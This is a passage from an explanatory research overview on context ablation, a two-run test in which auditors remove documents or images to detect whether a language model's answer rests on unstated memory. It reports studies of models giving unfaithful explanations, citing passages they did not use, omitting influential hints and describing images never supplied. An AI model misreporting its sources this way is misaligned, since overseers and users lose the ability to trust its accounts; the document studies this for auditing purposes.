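# Context ablation as a test of whether a model's answer rests on knowledge it does not state

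## The question and the two-run test

Context ablation tests where a language model's answer came from. A model given documents with a question can answer from those documents or from what it learned in training, and its explanation may name the wrong source. In the test, an overseer (anyone who has to decide how far to trust the answer, such as an auditor or developer) runs the model once with the documents and once without them, then compares the two runs.

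Suppose an auditor gives a model a company's annual filing from some years ago and asks whether the company will repay its loans. The model answers no and cites the debt ratio in the filing. The ratio may be a good reason, but the company went bankrupt the following year, and the model's training data included newspaper articles about the collapse. The auditor cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the answer came from the debt ratio or the news, because the model could have written the same explanation in either case.

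Both halves of this example are realistic. Filings do carry warnings. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) matched about 40,000 American annual filings to the 128 bankruptcies that followed within a year, and found that signs of distress in the narrative sections improved predictions over simple accounting figures. Models also remember what happened to companies. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on July 29, 2020, giving it only the firm's name, ticker and the date. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares traded up roughly 318%. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across the whole sample, such confident recall fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data end, which is good evidence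 that it came from memory.

### Terms

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It can be true or false. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) explains that a model recalls a fact from patterns spread over many weights, not from a single one. Context is the evidence supplied with a question in the model's input, such as a filing, retrieved passages or an X-ray. The question itself does not count as context here.

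Some researchers draw this line by looking only at the output. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, count a statement as contextual if the context entails it and as parametric otherwise. By that count, around 30% of a typical answer came from outside the context. This works for measuring how closely an answer follows its documents, but it would not help the auditor. The filing entails the statement about the debt ratio, so the statement would count as contextual even if the model had answered "no" because of the bankruptcy.

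A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It does not necessarily show how the model reached that answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the answer. In finance, an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which models generate coherent causal stories that the available evidence does not justify.

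Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer and each token (a word or piece of a word) while it processes text. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a run from these activations, without changing the model. Boer and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights.

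### Hidden reliance and ordinary background knowledge

An answer shows hidden reliance when parametric knowledge influenced it and that influence is not disclosed in the answer or the written reasoning. If the model had written "this company later went bankrupt", that would be a disclosure. The auditor might still reject the answer, but the reliance would not be hidden. If the model knew about the bankruptcy but would have read the filing the same way without that knowledge, there is no reliance, even if the model never mentions the bankruptcy.

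We need a test for whether something influenced a model's answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test suspected influences in the input, such as a user's suggestion, rather than in the model's memory. When the model gives the suggested answer, they remove the suggestion and ask the question four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model repeats the answer at most once, and as not influential if it repeats the answer three or four times. They leave cases with two repeats unscored. Failing to name an influential suggestion is an omission, and crediting one that made no difference is a false attribution. Hidden reliance is an omission in which the unnamed influence is the model's memory instead of a suggestion.

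Both errors are common. Nine of the eleven leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also credited 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had changed nothing. So a model's statement about its sources is weak evidence of what it did or didn't use, at least if the model has had no special training.

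Most use of parametric knowledge is harmless, and it is a large part of why people use these models. To read the filing, the model has to know what a debt ratio is and roughly what level is dangerous. Developers want more of this, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to recall facts better. Some questions need both the passage and the model's own knowledge. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) points to a benchmark with passages that are sufficient only when combined with what the model knows.

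Knowledge becomes a problem when it is about the particular case, such as how this company ended, rather than general background, such as what debt ratios mean. An experiment in *OpenMedReason* (2026) shows the difference between the two in medicine. When blank images replaced the real ones, the accuracy of five models fell by roughly 25%. The scores for medical knowledge in their reasoning fell by 19–26%, while those for perception and for the rationale fell by 32–76%. The models could still recall general clinical facts but could no longer connect them to the patient.

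### When silence matters

An unstated source matters when someone is using the answer to learn about the documents. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the bank's loan officers should have seen the default coming. An answer that rests on the later bankruptcy is useless for that purpose, even if it is true.

Forecasting has the same problem on a larger scale, because developers often test forecasting models on events that have already happened. If the model has memorized the outcomes, its score overstates how well it will do on companies whose outcomes are still unknown. Gao and colleagues found that news-based forecasts of share returns did better where the model's recall was stronger, and that one standard deviation more recall added about 32% to the forecast's usual effect.

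A doctor reads a model's report as evidence about the patient in the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models that were correct on 83–89% of images with lesions. After the researchers erased the lesion, the models still reported it in 41–62% of the images, so those reports did not rest on the lesion. The cause may be memory, but it may also be something in the rest of the picture, because the same models reported a lesion in only 9–31% of images that never had one, and in no blank image.

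The question also matters in legal disputes, where someone may have to answer for what a model wrote. Boer and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. No such rule existed, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The researchers argue that if the airline had known where the answer came from, it could have checked the answer against the actual policy.

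A model may cite a source for a claim it drew from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by changing a value in the retrieved passages and asking again. If the model kept to the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. This happened for 1.2–15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model. In the four larger models of the six, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that did come from the passages. When nobody has edited the passages, such a citation would often lead the reader to a text that agrees with the claim but had no part in producing it.

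### The two runs

Applied to the filing, the test goes like this:

1. The auditor runs the model with the filing and the question, and saves the answer, the chain of thought and, if the model's internals are accessible, the activations. This is the full run.
2. The auditor removes the filing and asks the same question with the same wording and settings. This is the closed-book run.
3. The auditor compares the two answers.
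4. The auditor compares the activations, either directly at tokens that both runs share, such as the last token of the question, or through a probe that scores each run.
5. The auditor reads the answer and the chain of thought from the full run and checks for a disclosure.

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the first three steps on 20 models, using 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. They asked each question once with its images and once without. A model could be right both times, only with the images, only without them, or neither time. When the images were removed, the commercial models' accuracy fell by 5.7 points on the questions for physicians and 39.8 points on those for public health nurses. An overall exam score would not show that difference. Their scoring needs an answer key, but the auditor only has to compare the two answers.

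In the closed-book run, the question has to name the company and the date so the model can recall the relevant facts. The model also needs a way to decline, which is why Gao and colleagues offered "unknown" as a third option. Models are bad at abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted examples that linguistics puzzles appeared to need and told three leading models to abstain if they lacked information. The models rarely did, and often still answered correctly. A closed-book "no" about the company could therefore be recall or a guess, and on a yes-or-no question a random guess would match the full run's answer half the time. Asking several times, as Zhou and colleagues do, at least shows whether the answer is stable.

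The test includes the fourth step because a model's answer can change without a matching change in its written reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from the prompts of a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to match. Overall, changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the forecast (0.22, compared with 0.57 for probes on the activations).

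In the fifth step, it matters which text the auditor reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) slipped hints into questions and found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. A disclosure in either place counts, but a customer who sees only the final answer will miss one in the reasoning trace, so it is worth recording where the disclosure appeared.

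Crossing the third step with the fifth gives four outcomes:

| | Model discloses the knowledge | Model does not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged without the context | Open use of memory: the model could answer without the filing and says what it knew | Suspected hidden reliance: the model could answer without the filing but credits only the filing |
| Answer changed without the context | Mixed use: the filing mattered, and the model also names its memory, perhaps giving it too much credit | Apparent reliance on the context: the filing mattered, and the model credits the filing |

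If the closed-book model also says no, the example falls in the top right cell. These classifications are provisional, because an unchanged answer can also come from clues in the question, as early tests on partial inputs showed. A changed answer doesn't rule out unstated knowledge either, since the filing may have helped the model recall something that the question alone did not. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that a failed attempt at recall tests one way of asking, "without establishing that the information is absent."

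### What the overseer cannot delete

The auditor can easily delete the filing but not the model's memory of the bankruptcy. Since each source could be present or absent, there are four possible runs. The two-run test includes the run with both sources and the run with memory alone. The most useful run would have the filing without any memory of the bankruptcy, but the auditor cannot do that run with an ordinary model.

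Telling a model to ignore the memory is not equivalent to running it without the memory. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told models to use only what people knew before a certain date, 52% of the advantage from knowing the outcomes remained. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a chain of thought that mentions no future facts does not rule out the influence of leaked knowledge. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that further training meant to remove a fact may only change how the model retrieves it, so that a rephrased question brings it back. Reported success at removing knowledge also depends on how researchers choose the target knowledge and how hard they try to recover it, according to the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

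The test measures the effect of the context directly, but the auditor has to infer the effect of the model's memory. If the model still says no without the filing, and guessing and clues in the question are unlikely explanations, the auditor learns that memory was enough to produce the answer. The auditor doesn't learn how the model would have judged the same filing from a company it had never heard of.

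## Measuring how much the answer changes when the context is removed

The auditor now has two runs of the same question and needs a number for how much they differ. Researchers mostly use four measures: answer agreement, the accuracy ratio, the log ratio and the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### Four measures

Answer agreement is the share of cases in which the full run and the closed-book run give the same answer. With many questions, the auditor counts the matches. With one question, the auditor can run the model many times each way and work out how often a random full run would match a random closed-book run:

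agreement = Σ P(a) × Q(a)

Here P(a) is the share of full runs that give answer a, Q(a) is the share of closed-book runs that do, and the sum covers every possible answer.

The accuracy ratio needs a set of questions with known answers:

accuracy ratio = closed-book accuracy ÷ full-run accuracy

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate without the context as with it. Guessing inflates the ratio, which will rarely fall below a half on yes-or-no questions. Subtracting a random guesser's score from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer figure.

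The log ratio follows the probability of one answer, normally the one the model gave in the full run:

log ratio = ln P(answer) − ln Q(answer)

With natural logarithms, the log ratio is measured in nats. Zero means the context made no difference to the answer's probability, and a positive number means the context made the answer more likely. Suppose the model assigns "no, the company will not repay" a probability of 0.90 with the filing and 0.85 without it. The log ratio is ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06 nats, so the filing hardly mattered. If the probability without the filing were 0.05, the log ratio would be about 2.89 nats, because the filing would have made the answer 18 times as likely. The two probabilities are worth reporting as well, because an answer that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a log ratio of about 4.6 nats but is still very unlikely.

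The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two whole distributions. It first averages them into a third distribution, M = ½(P + Q), and then measures how far each one lies from that average:

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) ln[Q(a)/M(a)]

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when they have no answer in common. Swapping the two runs doesn't change it. The divergence can detect changes that the log ratio misses. If "no" has probability 0.5 in both runs, but the other half moves from "yes" to "cannot tell", the log ratio for "no" is zero and the divergence is about 0.35. However, the divergence doesn't show which answer gained probability.

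For the filing, with only "yes" and "no" as possible answers, the measures come out like this:

| | Filing hardly matters | Filing matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" with the filing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "no" without it | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Answer agreement | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Log ratio (nats) | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.003 | 0.43 |

The log ratio and the divergence need probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Even when probabilities are available, a model that reasons before it answers has usually reached its answer by the time it writes "no", so the probability of that word will be close to 1 however much the filing contributed. In both cases the auditor can repeat the whole run many times and use the share of runs that end in each answer.

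### Telling a real change from noise

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In the left column of the table, one full run and one closed-book run will disagree 22% of the time, but even two full runs will disagree 18% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that the filing affected the answer.

The auditor needs more runs to detect a smaller change. Five runs of each kind will usually be enough to tell 0.90 from 0.05, but reliably telling 0.90 from 0.85 would take around 700 of each. Few audits need that precision, and it is often enough to show that the change is smaller than one that would matter.

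Developers can remove this randomness by making a model always choose its most probable word, but the answer may still change when someone rewords the question. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare any edit to a prompt with harmless rewordings of the same prompt. In 919 medical case descriptions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing the case changed about as many, so the first result alone doesn't show bias. The auditor can likewise reword the question several times with the filing still in place, then check that removing the filing changes the answer more often than rewording does.

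Without a baseline, an experiment can seem to show a large effect when there is none. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model to answer from five passages and to cite one after each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a different passage and asked again, to see whether the model would cite that passage instead. In one version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the model cited that passage in 79–90% of the new answers. The rate without the planted words was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the model already cited, so the planted words had, if anything, reduced the citations.

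In Khan and Bhuyan's main version, where the baseline is zero, the citation followed the words for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on web text. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single sentences, because sentences from one answer share a context and tend to be right or wrong together. The same applies to context ablation, where a hundred runs on one filing, though informative about that filing, give very little evidence about filings in general.

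### Removing part of the context

Removing the whole filing shows whether the answer depended on it, but not which part mattered. If the model's explanation attributes the answer to the paragraph on the debt ratio, the auditor can test whether that paragraph is necessary and whether it is sufficient. The paragraph is necessary if removing it makes the answer much less likely, and sufficient if the answer stays about as likely when only that paragraph remains.

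Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned both tests into formulas. Let C be the whole context, E the cited sentences and r the statement that the model made:

necessity = ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = ln p(r | E alone) − ln p(r | C)

Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.90 with the whole filing, 0.60 without the debt paragraph and 0.88 with that paragraph alone. Necessity is then about 0.41 nats and sufficiency about −0.02, so the paragraph passes both tests. If the model remembers the bankruptcy, the probability might be 0.89 in both of the reduced runs. Necessity would then be close to zero, but sufficiency would still be good, because almost any paragraph is sufficient for an answer the model already has. A good sufficiency score is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the paragraph unless the closed-book probability is low.

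Chuang and colleagues used these tests to train a model to cite better. When they add the two scores, the term for the whole context cancels, which leaves a simple reward:

reward = ln p(r | E alone) − ln p(r | C without E)

For each statement, the researchers sampled ten candidate lists of sentences to cite and kept the list with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer the better list, using pairs of answers that differed only in their citations. GPT-4o graded the citations on a benchmark of long documents, and the researchers combined completeness and precision into a single score out of 100. The score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, to 77.9 with training alone, and to 79.1 with both. Selecting by necessity alone or by sufficiency alone also helped, but less than selecting by their sum.

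The best-scoring lists were slightly longer than the rest, so the training taught the model to cite more text instead of better text. Its average citation grew from about 84 to 153 tokens, and on one dataset its precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the losing lists until both lists in a pair were about equally long.

These results show that the citations got better at supporting the statements, which is what GPT-4o was grading, but not that the model got better at identifying where its statements came from. The reward doesn't encourage the model to indicate when it used memory. If the model cites nothing, the formula gives minus the log ratio for the whole context, about −0.06 for the remembered bankruptcy. Citing any paragraph gives about zero, so the model scores slightly higher by citing something, even if the filing didn't affect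 the answer.

Later work has found important sentences with less computation. ContextCite, an earlier method, removes random sets of sentences 32 or 256 times and fits a linear model to estimate how much each sentence contributes. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence at a time and adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergence over every token of the response. The sentence with the largest total counts as the most important. On three question-answering datasets, this matched the sentence marked by human annotators about 10.7% more often than earlier methods and ran up to three times faster. It still takes one extra run per sentence, and the contexts in the hardest dataset had 94 sentences on average. The totals also grow with the length of the response, so they can rank sentences within one answer but are hard to compare between answers.

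Other researchers still reward the citation itself. *REFACT* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and got the best average results after adding a reward for citing content that can answer the question, which is close to the sufficiency test. Rewarding only correct answers does not seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three existing search agents trained this way, and none cited more faithfully than its base model, while one was slightly worse.

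How well do these measures identify answers that came from memory? Abbas and colleagues compared ten of them on the same claims, using their edited passages to decide which claims came from memory. They scored each measure by how often it ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results, averaged over six models, favour looking closely at one word:

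- Comparing the output distributions with and without the passages, at the exact token where the disputed value appears, scored about 0.79.
- Making the same kind of comparison over the whole sentence scored 0.67–0.70, because most words in a sentence say nothing about the source.
- Removing or isolating single passages scored 0.59–0.67.
- Checking whether the passages support the claim scored 0.51.

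Removing one passage works poorly because another passage, or the model's memory, can supply the same value. ContextCite did no better than chance on the one model tested. Probabilities from the full run alone were also useless on five of the six models, because a model that has the passage is confident whether or not its answer depends on it. This is a good reason to do a second run without the context.

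Even 0.79 is too low to act on, because so few claims came from memory that at best 45% of the flagged claims actually did. The best measures also mostly detect what the model already knew, which is not quite the same as what it used.

### Deleting an example that the answer needs

All these tests rely on the model's behaviour to identify which passages matter. It would help to know in advance which passages a question needs, then remove them and see what the model does. Majmudar and Filatova's linguistics puzzles, mentioned earlier, make this possible. In each puzzle, the solver gets sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and has to translate new sentences. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

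Majmudar and Filatova define a Question Damage Score for each example:

Question Damage Score of example j = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its correct answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero. The researchers made two versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example.

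The models rarely abstained. Across 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on a puzzle it had answered in its original form, Gemini 3 Flash did so twice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21 times. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't depend on whether the missing example was needed. Scores fell only a little. On the puzzles it attempted, Gemini's score fell from 74.7% to 70.4% after the targeted deletions.

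In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion that Gemini itself had judged would make the puzzle unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. The puzzles are public, so the model may have memorized the answers, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Even when a deletion removes the only appearance of a word, a good solver may be able to reconstruct it from other words with the same stem or ending. A deletion also affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so the score won't fall if the model had already answered those incorrectly.

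The scores are also noisy, because each model attempted each version only once. Deleting an example that no question needed sometimes lowered the score by as much as 40 points, so a rise of 20 points on one puzzle is weak evidence of anything. The low rate of abstention is a more reliable finding.

### Removing images without saying so

Images suit this test because a model that hasn't received an image cannot see what is in it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions came from 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and bird photographs. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most models.

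The researchers call such a description a mirage. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with convincing anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. The researchers also asked Gemini to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image 200 times, with a note in the prompt that one image was attached. Gemini reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer.

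GPT-5 graded the answers by reading only the responses, so it may have counted too many mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) later gave the same grading instructions to a smaller model and compared its grades with those of human annotators. This grader overcounted mirages when the tested model had received a wrong image, but agreed well with people when the image was blank. Since Asadi's team sent no image, their figure is probably about right.

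They then measured how much this affects test scores, using a "mirage score", which is the accuracy ratio from above written as a percentage. Across six benchmarks, the four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

Some of the accuracy that remains without the context comes from lucky guesses. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, a ratio of 71%. The questions have up to five options, so random guessing would score at least 20%. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies lowers the ratio to at most 57%, which is still high for a model that can't see the images.

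Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do from the wording of the questions alone. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It must have learned patterns linking the benchmark's questions to their answer options. This result seriously undermines the benchmark. It is less clear what the result implies about the leading models, which had not had that training, though naming the benchmark in the prompt did raise Gemini's accuracy without images.

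The accuracy ratio cannot separate these hints in the wording from memory of the case or general knowledge of what is likely.

### Telling the model to guess

In these tests, the researchers removed the images without telling the model. Many benchmark designers instead tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and it scored lower on all three when told to guess. The broadest benchmark covers 30 academic subjects, and GPT-5.1 scored higher with silent removal in 23 of them, lower in five and the same in two.

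The researchers suggest that the model works in two modes, and that when it acts as if the image were there, it uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. That is possible, but they tested only one model and did not look at its internals. The instruction to guess also asked the model to explain its choice, which may itself have changed the answer.

A closed-book score depends on the wording of the prompt, and asking for a guess can make a model look more dependent on the image than it is. Removing the filing without telling the model seems the better default for the auditor because it changes only one thing between the runs. The model may then invent a filing and cite its debt ratio, but that would at least show the auditor that such a citation is weak evidence.

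Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning up benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On three benchmarks this removed 74–77% of the questions, and the models' ranking changed on two. The method probably deletes too many questions, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right about half the time. The remaining questions are also a biased selection. GPT-5.1's score on the microscopy questions fell to 15.4%, worse than random guessing, presumably because the cleaning keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

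### What images add in ten domains

Ahmed and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with five models and 4,751 questions from ten domains. They report the accuracy gained from the image, which is full-run accuracy minus closed-book accuracy. It ranged from 0.012 on medical exam questions to 0.773 on scanned documents. The averages over the five models were:

| Domain | Main question format | Without image | With image | Gain |
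|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | open | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | open | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | open | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Chest radiographs | yes/no and open | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | yes/no and open | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Academic videos (Video-MMMU) | multiple choice | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
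| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | multiple choice | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM) | multiple choice | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the image adds 0.36 in one chest X-ray domain and 0.13 in the other, so the column is not a good measure of how well the models see. The format of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since a model can use a list of options even when it has no image. The MMMU-Pro figures are hard to interpret because an accuracy of 0.10 on questions with four options is below chance, which suggests a problem with the scoring or the format.

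At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. Guessing again explains much of this. On the microscopy questions the share was 74%, but at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 71%. Open questions are a better test because a random guess is almost never right, and on those the share was 17.5%.

Ahmed and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models learn to answer without the image. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. If a model's probabilities are as accurate as possible, its average log ratio for the correct answers over the training data equals the conditional mutual information, which is the amount that the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. A model that ignores the image completely does worse in training by exactly this amount. When the question almost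 determines the answer, the amount is tiny, so training does little to stop the model from ignoring the image. Training data also rarely contain missing images, so the model never learns to respond that the image is missing.

Their remedy was to train models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, for which the right response was to decline. The share of these inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. But the trained models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was fine, in 3.5–25% of cases for the model they trained four times.

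This is good for users, but it makes the closed-book run harder to interpret. A model with this training may decline to answer without the filing even though it remembers the bankruptcy. The answer then changes, so the filing appears to matter, and the test doesn't detect the memory.

### Choosing a model by its closed-book score

A closed-book run can also help a developer decide which model to use. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) studies search systems in which one model splits a question into parts, other models look up the parts, and a final model writes the answer from their reports. The researchers wanted to measure search quality, but if the final model already knew the answers, good results would be weak evidence of good searching.

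They therefore ran two candidates for the final role on 3,869 questions without any retrieved text. DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%, and the researchers chose Qwen. They had also dropped 256 questions that the system answered without searching, most of them from a dataset of simple single-fact questions. In the main experiments they ran every question four times and averaged the results, which reduces noise.

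The same study reports scores for single models that do their own searching. Qwen3-32B scored 31.38% with search, almost 13 points above its closed-book score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24%. If this is the DeepSeek model from the closed-book test, search added only 0.6 points, although the model may have answered different questions correctly with search.

Cai and colleagues take DeepSeek's high score as a sign that its training data overlap with the benchmarks. The score could also reflect broader factual knowledge, since many of the questions are about facts in Wikipedia. The explanation doesn't affect the choice of model, because either kind of knowledge would hide the effect of the search. Qwen is the better choice, but it still answers nearly one question in five from memory, and on those questions a correct answer doesn't show whether the search worked.

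## Why an unchanged answer does not settle the matter

If the auditor removes the filing and the model still answers no, the model can reach that answer without the filing. It may still have taken its original answer from the filing rather than from memory.

### Three causal models

The filing and the memory of the bankruptcy can combine in at least three ways. In overdetermination, either alone would be enough to make the model answer "no". With a fallback, the model answers from the filing when it has one and from memory only when it doesn't. In joint dependence, the model needs both to answer "no". The filing might name the company's largest customer, and the model might remember that this customer collapsed soon afterwards. The model's answer then depends on both facts, though its explanation may mention only the debt ratio.

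If the model discloses no outside knowledge, the two-run test comes out like this:

| | Overdetermination | Fallback | Joint dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the full run | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Answer in the closed-book run | "no" | "no" | a different answer |
| Did memory contribute to the full run? | yes | no | yes |
| What the test suggests | hidden reliance | hidden reliance | reliance on the filing |
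| Error | none | false alarm | miss |

The same point fits in two formulas. Let C be 1 if the filing is present and 0 if it is absent, and let M be the same for the memory:

overdetermination or fallback: the model says "no" when max(C, M) = 1

joint dependence: the model says "no" when min(C, M) = 1

The closed-book run sets C to 0 and leaves M at 1, so the maximum stays at 1 and the minimum drops to 0. The auditor cannot run the model with the filing but without the memory. That run would expose joint dependence, but it would not distinguish overdetermination from a fallback, because both follow the same formula in all four possible runs.

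How often the test goes wrong depends on how common each case is. Suppose the auditor tests 100 answers. In 10 of them the sources overdetermine the answer, in 40 the memory is only a fallback, in 20 the model needs both, and in 30 it remembers nothing relevant. The test flags the 50 answers that survive removal, and 40 of those flags are false alarms. Memory contributed to 30 answers, and the test misses 20 of them. In general:

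false alarms as a share of flags = fallback ÷ (fallback + overdetermination)

misses as a share of hidden reliance = joint dependence ÷ (joint dependence + overdetermination)

These numbers are invented, and the two runs are not enough to work out the real ones. The model can also fall back in the opposite direction, answering from memory and reading the filing only if it remembers nothing. When it does remember the answer, the flag is right and the filing contributed nothing, but the closed-book run looks the same whichever source the model tries first.

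Philosophers know these cases as problems for defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies them to research on the insides of neural networks, where experiments typically change one component and check whether the output changes. If two components each suffice for the output, changing either one alone has no effect, so the experiment misses both. The definition also wrongly implies that neither the filing nor the memory causes an overdetermined "no", even though the model would have answered differently if it had neither.

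Mueller also repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. A fallback has the same structure. The model read the debt ratio because the filing was there, and it said no because of that ratio, but it would also have said no without the filing. Comparing only the final answers misses the filing's effect on how the model reached its answer.

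### Extra copies of a fact

Repetition within a document causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long documents that give the same fact in more than one place, such as a chart and a paragraph. It measures the effect as the share of correct answers that stay correct when only the marked copy is hidden but become wrong when every copy is hidden.

Benchmarks can underrepresent the questions on which masking works poorly. One benchmark finds the evidence for each answer by masking parts of the page, and it drops ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions the researchers checked, it kept 68% of those whose fact had no copy but only 37% of those whose fact had one. Testing a masking method on this benchmark would therefore mostly use questions where masking works well. An auditor who removes the whole filing also removes any copies inside it, but not the copy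 in the model's memory.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how this extra copy affects the scores of individual passages. They compared models before and after further training, so the same material was new to one version and familiar to the other, and used four attribution methods to rank the passages by importance for each version. With Llama 3 8B, the two rankings overlapped by only 0.36–0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the methods or from other effects of the training. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew, and concluded that this doesn't work. A passage can get a low score because it is irrelevant or because the model already knows what it says.

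Trinh and colleagues treat the low score of a familiar passage as a mistake, which is fair if the passage still contributed to the answer. But if the model answered from memory and ignored the passage, the low score is correct. We can't tell which happened just by removing the passage.

They also propose accuracy-based versions of the sufficiency and necessity tests from the last section:

sufficiency = (accuracy with the top passages alone − closed-book accuracy) ÷ (full-run accuracy − closed-book accuracy)

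necessity = (full-run accuracy − accuracy without the top passages) ÷ (full-run accuracy − closed-book accuracy)

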